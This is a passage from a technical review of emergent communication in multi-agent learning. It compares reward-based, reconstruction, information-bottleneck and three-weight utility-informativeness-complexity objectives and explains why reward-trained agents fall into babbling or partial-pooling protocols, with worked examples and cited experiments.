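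It is unclear whether reward gradients always interfere with these objectives. Lo and colleagues, like Lin's group, found that adding them generally made results worse. *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) found the opposite in the goal game, where reward gradients cut the time from about 215 steps to 200 for autoencoded messages and from about 175 to 140 for contrastive ones. The paper's own method, which combines several contrastive and predictive losses, needed only about 120 steps, but its agents pass no explicit messages at run time, so that figure is weak evidence about communication.

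### The signalling game as a variational autoencoder

The ordinary reconstruction game already trains for high mutual information between the input $X$ and the message $M$, because its likelihood loss equals $H(X\mid M)$ with the best possible listener and is higher with any other. *Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the usual signalling game as maximising mutual information.

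Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, add a second term. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses its input into a random code, and pays a penalty when the distribution of codes for an input departs from a "prior", a distribution that doesn't depend on the input. With the speaker $S(m\mid x)$ as the encoder and the listener as the decoder, the objective becomes

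$$J\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x\mid m)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(S(m\mid x)\,\|\,P(m)\big)\big]$$

Here $R(x\mid m)$ is the probability the listener assigns to item *x* after hearing message *m*, $P(m)$ is the probability it assigns to *m* before hearing any message, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

On this reading, the usual game has a hidden prior under which all possible messages are equally likely. Most of the probability then falls on long messages, because they vastly outnumber short ones. With eight symbols and an end marker, each extra symbol multiplies the number of messages by eight. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that this partly explains why agents in earlier experiments gave long names to common objects. But a uniform prior adds only a constant to the objective, so any pull towards long messages must come from the randomness bonus that researchers usually add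 to the speaker's training.

A small language model inside the listener replaces the uniform prior and learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The penalty then includes the message's surprisal, $-\log P(m)$, which psycholinguists use to estimate how hard a sentence is to process. The speaker has to balance conveying more information against keeping its messages predictable.

This isn't a pure case for informativeness, as a short calculation shows. If the listener's guesses and its prior are both as good as possible, the first term of *J* equals $-H(X\mid M)$ and the divergence in the second equals $I(X;M)$, so

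$$J\;=\;-H(X)+(1-\beta)\,I(X;M)$$

The objective rewards more informative messages when *β* is below 1 and messages that carry no information when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every protocol gets the same score, including full pooling, where every input gets the same message, so only the limitations of real networks can favor one protocol over another. Ueda and Taniguchi start with *β* far below 1 and raise it to 1 during training, because otherwise the messages may stop depending on the input.

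Their experiment tested whether the messages break into word-like segments. The speaker described one of 4,096 objects in up to 32 symbols. Depending on the setting, the objects ranged from 2 attributes with 64 values each to 12 attributes with 2 values each. An algorithm marked a boundary wherever the next symbol became harder to predict. If the segments work like words, messages about objects with more attributes should contain more segments, and attributes with more values should require more distinct segments. Over 16 runs per setting, only the objective with the learned prior produced both patterns. It failed a third test, which required similarity between messages to track similarity between objects more closely when measured in segments than in single symbols. Both measures improved, but the single-symbol measure improved more.

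Taniguchi and colleagues extend the idea from a pair to a group. They treat language as a hidden variable that explains what all the agents observe, and communication as how the agents jointly infer it without seeing each other's internal states. In their main example, two agents look at the same object and one proposes a name. The other accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the name fits its own perception. Neither agent is rewarded for success, but over many rounds the procedure amounts to a standard sampling algorithm for names that fit both agents' observations. They also propose that human language pools a society's experience in this way, and that large language models recover some of that experience from text. They concede that direct evidence for this is limited.

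### Speakers with nothing to gain

If an agent gains nothing by informing others, its own reward does not train it to do so. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) applies the variational objective to this problem. Each agent learns to reconstruct its own observation from all the agents' messages, with a penalty when its distribution over messages departs from a flat prior. Lin's method is the special case with no penalty and a decoder that sees only the agent's own message.

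In one test, only one of two agents saw whether the correct answer was left or right, then both chose. Each earned 1 point for a correct choice and lost 0.1 for a wrong one, regardless of what the other did. Without communication, the pair can expect about 1.45 points in total. Agents trained with the variational objective came close to the maximum of 2, while agents that learned messages from their own reward did no better than agents without messages.

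That failure comes from the game's design, since the informed agent's reward never depends on what it sends. A designer could remove the problem by making the agents share their reward. Yoshida and Taniguchi did something similar by rewarding both agents only if both were right, and reward-trained messages then worked. However, these messages still took longer to learn and led to lower final rewards than the variational ones.

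These messages also describe only the current observation, a limitation that *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) addresses. Its agents build messages from a world model, a network that remembers past observations and predicts what comes next. In one game, a stationary speaker that earns nothing watches an apple fall but loses sight of it in one row, and a listener that can't see it coming has to be standing in the right column. Typical returns were 28.53 with messages from the world model, 5.52 with the 2025 method, 5.93 for world-model agents without messages, and 38.21 for world-model agents that shared their observations directly.

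The world model isn't enough without messages. But the contribution of memory itself is uncertain, because the 2025 method differs in its whole learning algorithm as well as in the source of its messages, and no condition gave world-model agents messages based only on the current observation.

In a second game, the speaker sees which of 16 squares hides a reward. The results suggest that it helps to have many more possible messages than squares. A single symbol with 20 possible values is enough to identify the square, but gave a return of only 19.72. Four symbols with five values each, which allow 625 messages, gave 39.85. Takayama and colleagues didn't analyse what the messages contained.

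### Detail the task does not need

The main objection to informative messages is that they use up capacity on details that don't matter. A speaker with only two words in the four-item game has this problem. Squared error favours the neighbour code, which is useless for the outer-or-inner task, and mutual information is the same for both codes. More words would solve the problem in that game, but an agent with a camera would need an enormous number of bits to report everything it sees. Lin and colleagues concede that their method may fail where agents have to be selective, because it makes them share what they observe "indiscriminately".

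A designer can reduce the waste by changing what the message has to preserve. Lin's agents reconstruct an image's features rather than its pixels, and the contrastive loss favours information that lasts through an episode over details that appear only briefly. Both choices are guesses about what listeners will need. A speaker trained with the contrastive loss could easily leave out a brief warning that only it can see.

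The experiments so far barely test the objection. In both games that Takayama's group used, the speaker observes almost nothing except what the listener needs, and in the left-or-right game it observes only a single relevant bit. The grid games include a little more irrelevant information, and photographs include a lot. The autoencoding agents' reward of 0.348 in the image game leaves much room for improvement, but wasted message capacity may not be the reason, since agents that broadcast their entire hidden state did no better.

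None of these experiments changes the task after training either, so they support the claim about faster learning much better than the claim about reuse. The closest thing to a test of reuse is the classifier that predicted the goal's location from messages. This was a new task for existing messages, but the original listeners already needed that information.

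## The case for weighing utility, informativeness and complexity together

Agents trained on reward tend to leave out of their messages whatever the current task doesn't need. Training them to be informative instead can use up capacity on details that no task will ever need. As a compromise, Tucker and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the designer assign weights to utility, informativeness and complexity and train the agents on the weighted total. They extended the proposal in 2025. It builds on an older two-term objective that ignores the task.

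### Trading bits against misunderstanding

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, wanted to explain why languages divide up the colours as they do. They used the information bottleneck (IB), a principle for compressing an input as far as possible while keeping information about a chosen variable. In their model, speaker and listener together minimise

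$$I(X;M)\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(B_x\,\|\,\hat B_m)\big]$$

The first term is complexity, and the expected divergence in the second is the negative of informativeness. The number *β* is the most bits of complexity that the pair should add to remove one bit of misunderstanding.

The divergence can also be written in terms of mutual information. Let *T* be the true state that the beliefs are about, such as the exact colour. Then

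$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(B_x\,\|\,\hat B_m)\big]\;=\;I(X;T)-I(M;T)$$

The protocol doesn't affect $I(X;T)$, the information that the speaker's input carries about the true state *T*, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising $I(M;T)$, the information that the message carries about *T*. The speaker bases its message only on its input, so $I(M;T)$ can't exceed $I(X;M)$. Each bit of complexity therefore reduces the divergence by at most one bit, and when *β* is 1 or less, the pair can do no better than if the speaker stayed silent.

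Above 1, the best protocol depends on how precise the beliefs are. If the speaker is certain of the item, the divergence is $H(X\mid M)$ and the objective becomes

$$I(X;M)+\beta H(X\mid M)\;=\;\beta H(X)+(1-\beta)\,I(X;M)$$

This is the same trade-off as in Ueda and Taniguchi's objective, except that *β* multiplies the other term. Each extra bit therefore raises the cost if *β* is below 1 and lowers it if *β* is above 1. With the four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, a *β* of 0.9 gives a cost of 1.8 for silence, 1.9 for any two-word code that splits the items evenly, and 2.0 for one word per item. At a *β* of 1.1, the costs are 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The optimum switches from silence to one word per item at *β* = 1, where all the codes tie, and a two-word code is never the single best choice.

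In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved that this kind of jump occurs whenever the variable to be recovered is a function of the input, and nearly occurs when the variable is nearly a function of the input. They also trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits while keeping the identity of the digit. Whatever the weight, the network ended up in one of three states: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. It collapsed to a single cluster sooner than the theory predicts, at any *β* below about 2.2 in the notation used here.

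Kolchinsky and colleagues then penalised the square of the complexity, which gives each weight a different optimal number of bits. The network now produced ten, six, three or one clusters, depending on the weight. But the groupings were arbitrary, and runs with the same weight grouped the digits differently. One run with three clusters put 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight digits in the third. Mutual information doesn't depend on which items are alike, so no penalty on the number of bits can favour the near-item code over the task code.

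Graded categories, in which similar items share a word and the words become finer as *β* rises, need some measure of similarity, which overlapping beliefs provide. In the earlier example, where perceptual noise has a standard deviation of 1, the loss at *β* = 2 is 2.32 bits for silence, 1.32 for the near-item code, 3.00 for the task code and 2.00 for one word per item. The near-item code is the best possible protocol from just above *β* = 1 to about 4.9.

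Beyond that, the speaker should start to distinguish 0 from 1 and 10 from 11, but only by favouring one word over another. Zaslavsky and colleagues give the general form of the optimal speaker, which chooses its words at random:

$$S(m\mid x)\;\propto\;P(m)\,2^{-\beta D_{KL}(B_x\,\|\,\hat B_m)}$$

The speaker is more likely to choose a word that it uses often and that gives the listener a belief close to its own. Two items that the speaker can hardly tell apart get similar mixtures of words, and each mixture concentrates on fewer words as *β* rises. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a short companion paper on the colour model, describes vocabulary growth as a series of phase transitions at which the number of distinguishable categories changes.

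A distance measure also works in place of the divergence. With squared error, the near-item code is the best of the four codes for any *β* between 0.04 and 4, even when the speaker is certain of the item.

### One objective with three weights

The IB objective gives the speaker the same words whatever the listener has to do with them. In the noisy version of the four-item game, a speaker trained with *β* = 2 would settle on the near-item code, and the listener would still be guessing whether the item was outer or inner. Tucker and colleagues therefore add the expected reward and have the agents jointly maximise

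$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(B_x\,\|\,\hat B_m)\big]\;-\;\lambda_C\,I(X;M)$$

Only the ratios of the weights matter, since doubling all three doesn't change which protocol scores best. If all the weight is on complexity, the best speaker is silent. If all the weight is on informativeness, the best speaker describes its input in full. If all the weight is on utility, the best speaker serves the task, but the objective doesn't distinguish a simple protocol from a needlessly complex one that earns the same reward.

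Setting $\lambda_U$ to zero gives the IB objective, with $\beta=\lambda_I/\lambda_C$. Setting $\lambda_I$ to zero leaves a trade-off between reward and bits, which is similar to an IB objective whose target is a task variable, as in *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) and *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking* (2026).

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) wrote the informativeness term as a distance between the speaker's input and the listener's reconstruction in an early workshop version, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*. With squared error as the distance, the near-item code succeeds half the time, leaves an error of 0.25 and uses one bit, so its total is $0.5\lambda_U-0.25\lambda_I-\lambda_C$. The table gives the total of each code for the four items under four sets of weights, with the best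 in bold.

| Weights (λU, λI, λC) | Silence | Near items share a word | Task code | One word each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.1) | −24.75 | 0.15 | −24.35 | **0.80** |
| (0.1, 1, 1) | −25.20 | **−1.20** | −26.15 | −1.90 |
| (1, 0.001, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.40 | **0.87** | 0.80 |
| (1, 0.001, 1) | **0.47** | −0.50 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

Each code is optimal for some set of weights. The task code is optimal only when $\lambda_I$ is very small, because its squared error is large. With $\lambda_U$ at 1 and $\lambda_C$ at 0.1, a code with one word for each item becomes optimal once $\lambda_I$ exceeds about 0.004.

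Silence has the best total in the last row only because the table leaves out speakers that save bits by sometimes sending the wrong word at random. With a weight of 1 per bit, the best such version of the task code is wrong a third of the time, uses only 0.08 bits and has a total of 0.56. Randomness makes almost no difference in the other three rows.

A random speaker can also make better use of a fractional number of bits. The code with one word for 0, one for 1 and a third for both 10 and 11 uses 1.5 bits, with a success rate of 0.75 and a squared error of 0.125. A speaker that has a word for every item, but confuses 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 about one time in nine, also uses 1.5 bits, with a success rate of 0.89 and a squared error of 0.10. This speaker is the best choice for weights of about (1, 1, 0.6). No weights make the three-word code the single best choice, because its complexity,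 error and success rate are all exactly halfway between those of the near-item code and those of the code with one word per item.

The case for using all three terms is strongest when utility has by far the largest weight. The other two terms then only decide between protocols that earn the same reward, a choice the designer can't control by training on reward alone. In the four-item game, these protocols are the task code and one word for each item, and the second scores higher overall when $25.25\lambda_I$ is greater than $\lambda_C$. A designer who expects the task to change can lower $\lambda_C$ until the speaker names every item, and one who needs the shortest messages can raise it.

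A small weight on utility can likewise break ties between equally informative protocols. In the steering-wheel example, it selects a way of halving the circle that helps the driver keep straight.

Recovering the speaker's input can itself be a task, so the three-part objective seems to be task reward for two tasks with a penalty on complexity. However, a designer can add the reconstruction task without knowing what tasks the agents will face later. Tucker and colleagues leave open how informativeness relates to reward over many tasks.

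### How VQ-VIB trains the messages

Tucker's group trains agents on a computable substitute for the three-part objective, using a method called the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB).

The speaker's network turns the input into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution in a space of a few dimensions. The speaker draws a point *z* from that distribution and sends the vector nearest to it, from a codebook of *K* learned vectors, as the message. On the listener's side, a decoder estimates the speaker's input from the message, and a policy combines the message with the listener's own observation to choose an action.

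The gradient can pass through the sampling of *z* because the speaker can draw standard noise first, then scale and shift it using the variance and mean it has computed. Choosing the nearest vector blocks the gradient, so that step uses the straight-through estimator.

The price on complexity applies to *z*, before the speaker picks a codebook vector. It rests on two inequalities:

$$I(X;M)\;\le\;I(X;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]$$

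Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the speaker's Gaussian for input *x*. The first inequality holds because the message depends on the input only through *z*, so picking a codebook vector can't add information about the input. The second holds for any fixed distribution *r*, and the researchers use a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty therefore pulls every input's mean towards the origin and every variance towards 1. As $\lambda_C$ rises, the distributions for different inputs overlap more, and the speaker uses fewer codebook vectors overall. The speaker must have some noise, because the penalty would be infinite if the variance were zero.

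The bound can be quite loose. For example, if two equally likely inputs have means at −2 and 2 on a line, with a variance of 1 and codebook vectors at the two means, the speaker sends the wrong vector about 2% of the time. The message then carries 0.84 bits, but the penalty is 2.89 bits.

For informativeness, the substitute is the squared error of the decoder's reconstruction. In *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues prove that this error bounds the divergence by replacing the ideal listener with one whose belief is always a single Gaussian. Squared error therefore penalizes the task code much more than the divergence does, because a listener that hears the word for "outer" should believe in two separate possibilities, 0 and 11, and a single Gaussian can't represent both. The researchers suggest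 that this restriction may make the model a more plausible account of cognition, since the speaker's own beliefs are also single Gaussians.

The objective has three other, smaller terms. Two pull the codebook vectors and the points that select them towards each other. The third slightly penalizes the entropy of the speaker's word use, which breaks ties between codes that differ only in how many interchangeable words they have.

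The 2025 paper adds a second version of the method, in which the speaker computes *z* without noise and then chooses a codebook vector at random, with nearer vectors more likely. The bound used to penalize complexity is now the divergence between those probabilities and a uniform choice among all *K* vectors. If the speaker always uses the same word for a given input, this divergence is $\log_2 K$ bits, however few words it uses overall. With 100 vectors, it is 6.64 bits even if the speaker sends the same vector for every input. Minimizing the bound alone therefore does not push such a speaker to use fewer words, so the entropy penalty matters more in this version.

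To get a range of protocols, the researchers first train a pair of agents with little or no penalty on complexity, and then raise $\lambda_C$ in small steps, a procedure known as annealing. The same pair passes through a series of protocols, from detailed to coarse, while the codebook stays the same size. This takes less computation than training a new pair for every level of complexity, and a designer can stop wherever the balance looks right.

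The decoder needs the speaker's true input as its training target. This is easy to provide in a simulation, but Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people could estimate informativeness without access to each other's mental states.

### Guiding a partner to a target

Besides games with colours and photographs, Tucker's group tested the objective in a flat simulated world. The speaker sees the location of a target and can send one message at the start of each 100-step episode. The listener has to travel to the target but can't see which location it is. Both agents' reward is the negative of the listener's distance from the target. The target is one of nine fixed landmarks in one version of the world and can be anywhere on the map in the other, called the uniform world. The agents learn by the method of Lowe and colleagues, which passes no gradients from the listener's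 policy to the speaker. The group ran each setting five times.

Tucker and colleagues compared VQ-VIB with three other kinds of speaker, all trained on the same three-part objective with the same decoder and listener design. A one-hot speaker chooses among symbols that have no built-in relation to each other. A prototype speaker also chooses a symbol, but sends the symbol's learned vector with some noise added. A continuous speaker isn't limited to a fixed set of messages, so the researchers treat its reward as an upper bound.

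The first experiments varied the informativeness weight $\lambda_I$, keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1 and $\lambda_C$ at 0. Higher values of $\lambda_I$ led to faster learning and higher rewards for every kind of speaker, in both worlds. The 2025 paper reports the same pattern in the uniform world with a $\lambda_C$ of 0.01, and similar trends for smaller values. This fits the earlier argument that reconstruction gives the speaker feedback on every message.

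The supplementary material contrasts this result with that of Lin and colleagues, who got worse results when they combined reward with reconstruction. Lin's group added reward to a reconstruction objective, while Tucker's group added reconstruction to a reward objective. The two results are compatible because a mixture could easily beat reward alone and still lose to reconstruction alone. The navigation experiments can't test this possibility because $\lambda_U$ never fell below 1.

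The results are good evidence that informativeness helps agents learn. But as in the games of Takayama's group, what the speaker sees is what the listener needs, so the results don't show how much informativeness would hinder the agents if most of what the speaker saw were irrelevant.

To vary the pressure against complexity, the researchers kept $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_I$ at 1 and raised $\lambda_C$ by 0.000008 in each of 10,000 episodes, to a final value of 0.08. The one-hot and prototype speakers stopped communicating at that rate, so the researchers raised $\lambda_C$ half as fast for them. As $\lambda_C$ rose, complexity and reward both fell. The speakers divided the map into larger regions with a word for each, and the listeners ended up at fewer different places.

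VQ-VIB speakers earned more reward at a given complexity than one-hot or prototype speakers did. In the uniform world, increasing the codebook from 9 vectors to 100 improved VQ-VIB substantially and brought it close to the continuous speaker, while the other two gained much less. The larger codebook was better even at complexities below $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, which nine words can reach. Tucker and colleagues had expected this because they thought agents do better to start with many possible messages and gradually simplify than to start with few. If they are right, penalizing complexity is better than fixing a limit on the vocabulary, at least for this kind of speaker.

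The researchers attribute VQ-VIB's advantage to the layout of its codebook, in which neighbouring vectors came to represent neighbouring places. This is plausible because when noise in *z* makes the speaker send the wrong vector, it will usually be a neighbour of the right one, and the listener will end up only slightly off target. One-hot symbols are all equally far apart, so the listener has to learn each one separately.

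However, the comparison "at a given complexity" is inexact, because the plots show the upper bound on mutual information that each speaker trained on, and these bounds differ. The bounds for VQ-VIB and the prototype speaker compare one Gaussian with another, while the bound for the one-hot speaker compares its choice of symbols with a uniform choice. In the nine-landmark world, the plotted complexities reach about 4.5 bits, although nine equally likely landmarks contain only 3.17 bits of information. A looser bound makes a speaker look less efficient than it is. VQ-VIB may still be the best of the three, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

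### Weights in different units

The most obvious objection to the three-part objective is that its weights multiply quantities in different units. Reward is measured in points the designer chooses, reconstruction error in squared distance, and complexity in bits, so the sizes of the weights don't show which pressure is strongest. In the four-item game, weights of (1, 0.001, 0.1) select the task code. Measuring the same positions in tenths of a unit makes every squared error a hundred times larger, and the same weights then select one word for each item.

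The settings in the colour experiments illustrate the problem. To get similar ranges of complexity, Tucker's group raised $\lambda_C$ by 0.01 per pass through the data for VQ-VIB speakers and by 0.1 for one-hot speakers. They set $\lambda_I$ to 1 when gradients could flow from listener to speaker, and to 50 when the speaker learned by REINFORCE.

Weighing the three objectives together matters most when researchers draw conclusions from the weights themselves. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents to name objects in photographs, using many combinations of weights that sum to 1. The agents came closest to English with weights of 0.005 for utility, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for complexity. The researchers conclude that informativeness appears to be "the main driver of emergent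 communication", with weaker but still crucial pressures from utility and complexity.

Their own results allow a rough comparison of the pressures. Agents trained only for informativeness had a reconstruction error of 0.13 and used about 8 bits. Agents trained only to minimise complexity had an error of 0.32 and used almost no bits. Multiplied by the best-fitting weights, the difference in error comes to about 0.19 and the difference in bits to about 0.12, so the two pressures are of similar size although one weight is 65 times the other. Gualdoni and colleagues notice that $\lambda_C$ "seems to act at a very small scale", and the difference in units is probably a large part of the reason. The same comparison supports their view that utility matters less than informativeness. Success rose from 0.58 for agents trained only to minimise complexity to 0.95 for those trained only on utility, and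 at a weight of 0.005 that difference adds only 0.002.

One good reply for Tucker's group is that the method doesn't require the weights to rank anything. The 2022 paper calls them Lagrange multipliers. The ratio $\lambda_C/\lambda_U$ is the increase in reward needed to justify one more bit of complexity, and an amount of reward per bit makes sense even though the two have no common unit, just as a price in pounds per kilo does. At the end of the navigation runs, each extra bit had to raise reward by 0.08 units or reduce squared error by an equivalent amount. The main findings of that paper and its 2025 successor also concern what happens when one weight changes and the others stay fixed, and the choice of units doesn't affect the direction of such a change.

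Informativeness and complexity can also share a unit. The original IB objective measures both in bits, so when Zaslavsky and colleagues find values of *β* only slightly above 1 for the world's colour vocabularies, they can fairly conclude that accuracy matters only slightly more than simplicity. Squared error loses this shared unit, but a designer can restore it approximately by measuring distances in standard deviations of the speaker's perceptual noise. Half the squared error is then an upper bound on the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Reward has no similar conversion, so the designer still has to decide how much task success a bit is worth.

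## Can reward alone find a working protocol?

A training objective determines which protocol scores best, but the agents still have to find that protocol. Reward-trained agents sometimes end up sending messages that carry no information about the speaker's input, even when a good protocol would get them much more reward. The listener learns to ignore these messages. Changing a message then has no effect on what the listener does, so the reward gives the speaker no reason to prefer one message to another.

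### Why an empty channel can persist

In the game with items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, suppose the speaker has two words, a and b. It sends a with probability 1/2 + *s* for an outer item and 1/2 − *s* for an inner one. The listener answers "outer" with probability 1/2 + *l* after a and 1/2 − *l* after b. If either correct answer pays 1, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac12 + 2sl$$

A small increase in *s* raises the reward at a rate of 2*l*, so the speaker can learn only to the extent that the listener already responds. Likewise, the listener learns at a rate of 2*s*. When both are zero, neither agent has anything to learn from. But in this version of the game, almost any small chance deviation grows, so the agents will usually escape this point.

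The agents can't escape so easily if a correct "outer" pays 1 and a correct "inner" pays only 0.4. Without a message, the listener should always say "outer". It should switch to "inner" only when a word makes an inner item more than 71% likely, because below that "outer" pays more on average. A speaker whose words are right 60% of the time therefore earns nothing extra, and has to become much more reliable before the reward rises.

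In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue that when a task has a single best policy without communication, the listener should ignore a speaker whose messages are close to random. They add that the usual bonus for randomness makes this worse by pushing the speaker back towards random messages. But Kharitonov and colleagues found that training tended to fail without the bonus.

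Game theorists call it "babbling" when players ignore each other's messages. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that adding free messages to a game never removes its old equilibria, because the players can ignore the messages and play as before. A training run that ends with a useless channel has therefore converged, but to the wrong equilibrium. The paper concludes that the remedy is a device for selecting equilibria "rather than a better optimiser". This contrast is probably too sharp, because how agents learn can determine which equilibrium they reach.

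### Pooling in small games

The simplest reward learners in Lewis's game draw balls from urns. The speaker has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals, and the listener has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Each player always returns the ball it drew, and adds another like it only after a success.

With two equally likely states, these learners reach a perfect signalling system with probability 1, but with more states they often don't. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) gives simulated failure rates of about 9% for three states, 21% for four and 59% for eight. The failed runs end in partial pooling, where some states share a signal.

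Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that such endings can persist however long learning runs. Their learners can settle, with positive probability, into any arrangement in which states that share a signal have no other signal. For example, the speaker might use word A for items 0 and 1, word B for item 10, and words C and D interchangeably for item 11. A listener that has to name the item is then right three quarters of the time. If the speaker tries C for item 1, the listener answers 11 and neither player gains. The expected payoff never falls on average during learning, yet the players can still get stuck. Every signal stays in use in these arrangements, so the theorem establishes partial pooling, not a complete collapse to one message.

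Other learners avoid the problem using the same information about success and failure. In the 2021 paper, players keep a choice until it fails a set number of times in a row, then switch at random. They reach a signalling system with probability 1 in every game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, except the two-state game when both players switch after a single failure. Shearer (2025) proved a similar result in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* for a rule in which the speaker considers one signal at a time and is less likely to pick a signal it has used for other states. Barrett and Zollman (2008) found in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* that forgetting old experience also helps, because early partial successes then stop reinforcing a poor protocol.

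Partial pooling may be harder to eliminate than babbling. In the sender-receiver game of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), reward-driven learners always abandoned babbling, but they pooled many states near the two ends of the range, even when the speaker initially revealed every state. The speaker kept trying random messages, so the listener treated a message for an extreme state as partly evidence of less extreme ones.

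These results show that reward can provide enough information for agents to find a perfect protocol. But the successful learning rules keep a separate record for each state and signal, which isn't practical for a network that takes images as input and has billions of possible messages.

### Extra rewards for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept ordinary reward learning and added a term for each agent. The speaker's term favours messages that vary overall but are fairly predictable for any given input. In principle, this means rewarding the mutual information between message $M$ and input $X$, $H(M)-H(M\mid X)$. Rewarding it directly gave poor solutions, so they rewarded a high $H(M)$ and penalised deviations of $H(M\mid X)$ from a target, usually about half its maximum. The listener's term favours acting differently when a message is present than when it is blanked out.

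In their first game, the speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages, and the listener saw another digit and had to name the sum. In their second game, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for a long time. The table shows how many of 50 runs scored above a threshold that indicates useful communication.

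| Extra terms | Digit sums: successful runs | Treasure: successful runs | Treasure: average reward in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 14.67 |
| Speaker's | 98% | 84% | 14.69 |
| Listener's | 88% | 64% | 14.95 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.41 |

In the digit game, the researchers also measured how much each agent could gain by using the channel better. When they trained with either agent's term, the other agent's possible gain rose first. Each term thus gives the other agent something to learn from, as the 2*sl* in the four-item game would suggest.

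The speaker's term tripled the number of successful treasure runs but hardly changed the reward in those runs. In many runs with the extra terms, the agents still found only a mediocre protocol. In the run with the median reward, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. Eccles and colleagues expected such limits, since most ways of maximising these terms don't earn much reward. They meant the terms only to get the agents using the channel.

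Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded the speaker for changing what others do, measured as the divergence between the listener's action probabilities given the message and its average probabilities over other messages. They argued that a listener trained on its own reward will change its behaviour only for useful messages, so influence should require useful information. In two resource-sharing games, agents trained this way collected more total reward for most of training. In one game, the best setting gave no task reward to the part of the network that chose messages.

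When Eccles and colleagues tried an influence reward in the digit game, none of 50 runs succeeded. They suggest that the most influential message for a fixed listener need not depend on the speaker's input. Another difficulty is that if the listener ignores every message, all messages have zero influence, so the influence reward is as uninformative as the task reward. The games differ too much to say why the influence reward worked in one study and not the other.

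### Passing on a rule in eight symbols

Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, tested the trap on a much harder task. The speaker sees two to four worked examples of a rule that transforms a coloured grid, such as "rotate, then recolour". It then sends a message of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, which allows about a trillion messages. The listener, which Capone calls the executor, sees only the message and a new grid, and must produce the transformed grid.

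The rules combine up to three of 30 basic operations. The main test uses 100 three-step rules whose transformations the agents never saw in training, even in the rotated, reflected or recoloured forms used to vary the training examples. An answer counts as correct only if the entire grid is right.

Capone compared two ways of training the speaker. One used REINFORCE, with a reward for the listener's accuracy. The other passed the listener's error gradient back through the symbols with a straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. Some speakers trained on all the rules mixed together from the start, while others trained on them in stages.

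| Speaker's training | Order of the rules | New three-step rules solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Mixed from the start | 2.3% |
| Reward | Pairs before single operations | 3.2% |
| Reward | Single operations, then pairs, then triples | 15.8% |
| Reward and an information term | Mixed from the start | 15.0% |
| Listener's gradient | Any of the three orders | 18.4% to 19.3% |

A channel of unrestricted real-valued vectors reached 19.2%, so the symbols themselves were not the main limit.

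Reward-trained speakers that met all the rules at once scored low because they sent nearly the same message whatever they saw. Staging probably helps because a constant message does measurably worse than a varied one when the task consists of a few dozen equally likely single operations, so the speaker never settles on it. Capone also tried giving each symbol its own credit, adding more episodes with single operations and sampling more messages per episode, but none of these made mixed training work.

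The information term did. It is a version of the speaker's term from Eccles and colleagues, and adds the following to the speaker's loss for each symbol position:

$$-0.1\,\big[H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)}\big]$$

Here $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the speaker's symbol probabilities after they are averaged over a batch of episodes, and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy within an episode. The bracket is zero if every episode gets the same probabilities, and grows as the symbols depend more on what the speaker sees. It estimates the mutual information between the input and one symbol. The term uses only the speaker's probabilities, so, like autoencoding the messages, it works even while the listener ignores the channel.

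With the information term, mixed training did about as well as staged training. Staged training did 0.8 percentage points better (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 3.0). This is strong evidence for Capone's explanation, because the term removes the collapse without changing the order of the rules.

More varied messages did not produce a working protocol. When its reward depended only on the cells that a rule changes, the speaker used about twice as many names for the 30 operations. But its messages identified a new three-step rule in only 10% to 11% of episodes, compared with 8% to 10% for collapsed codes and 24% to 35% for staged ones. The pair solved 1.9% of the new rules. Across 50 reward-trained runs in twelve conditions, the ranking by accuracy closely matched the ranking by how often the message identified the rule, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match).

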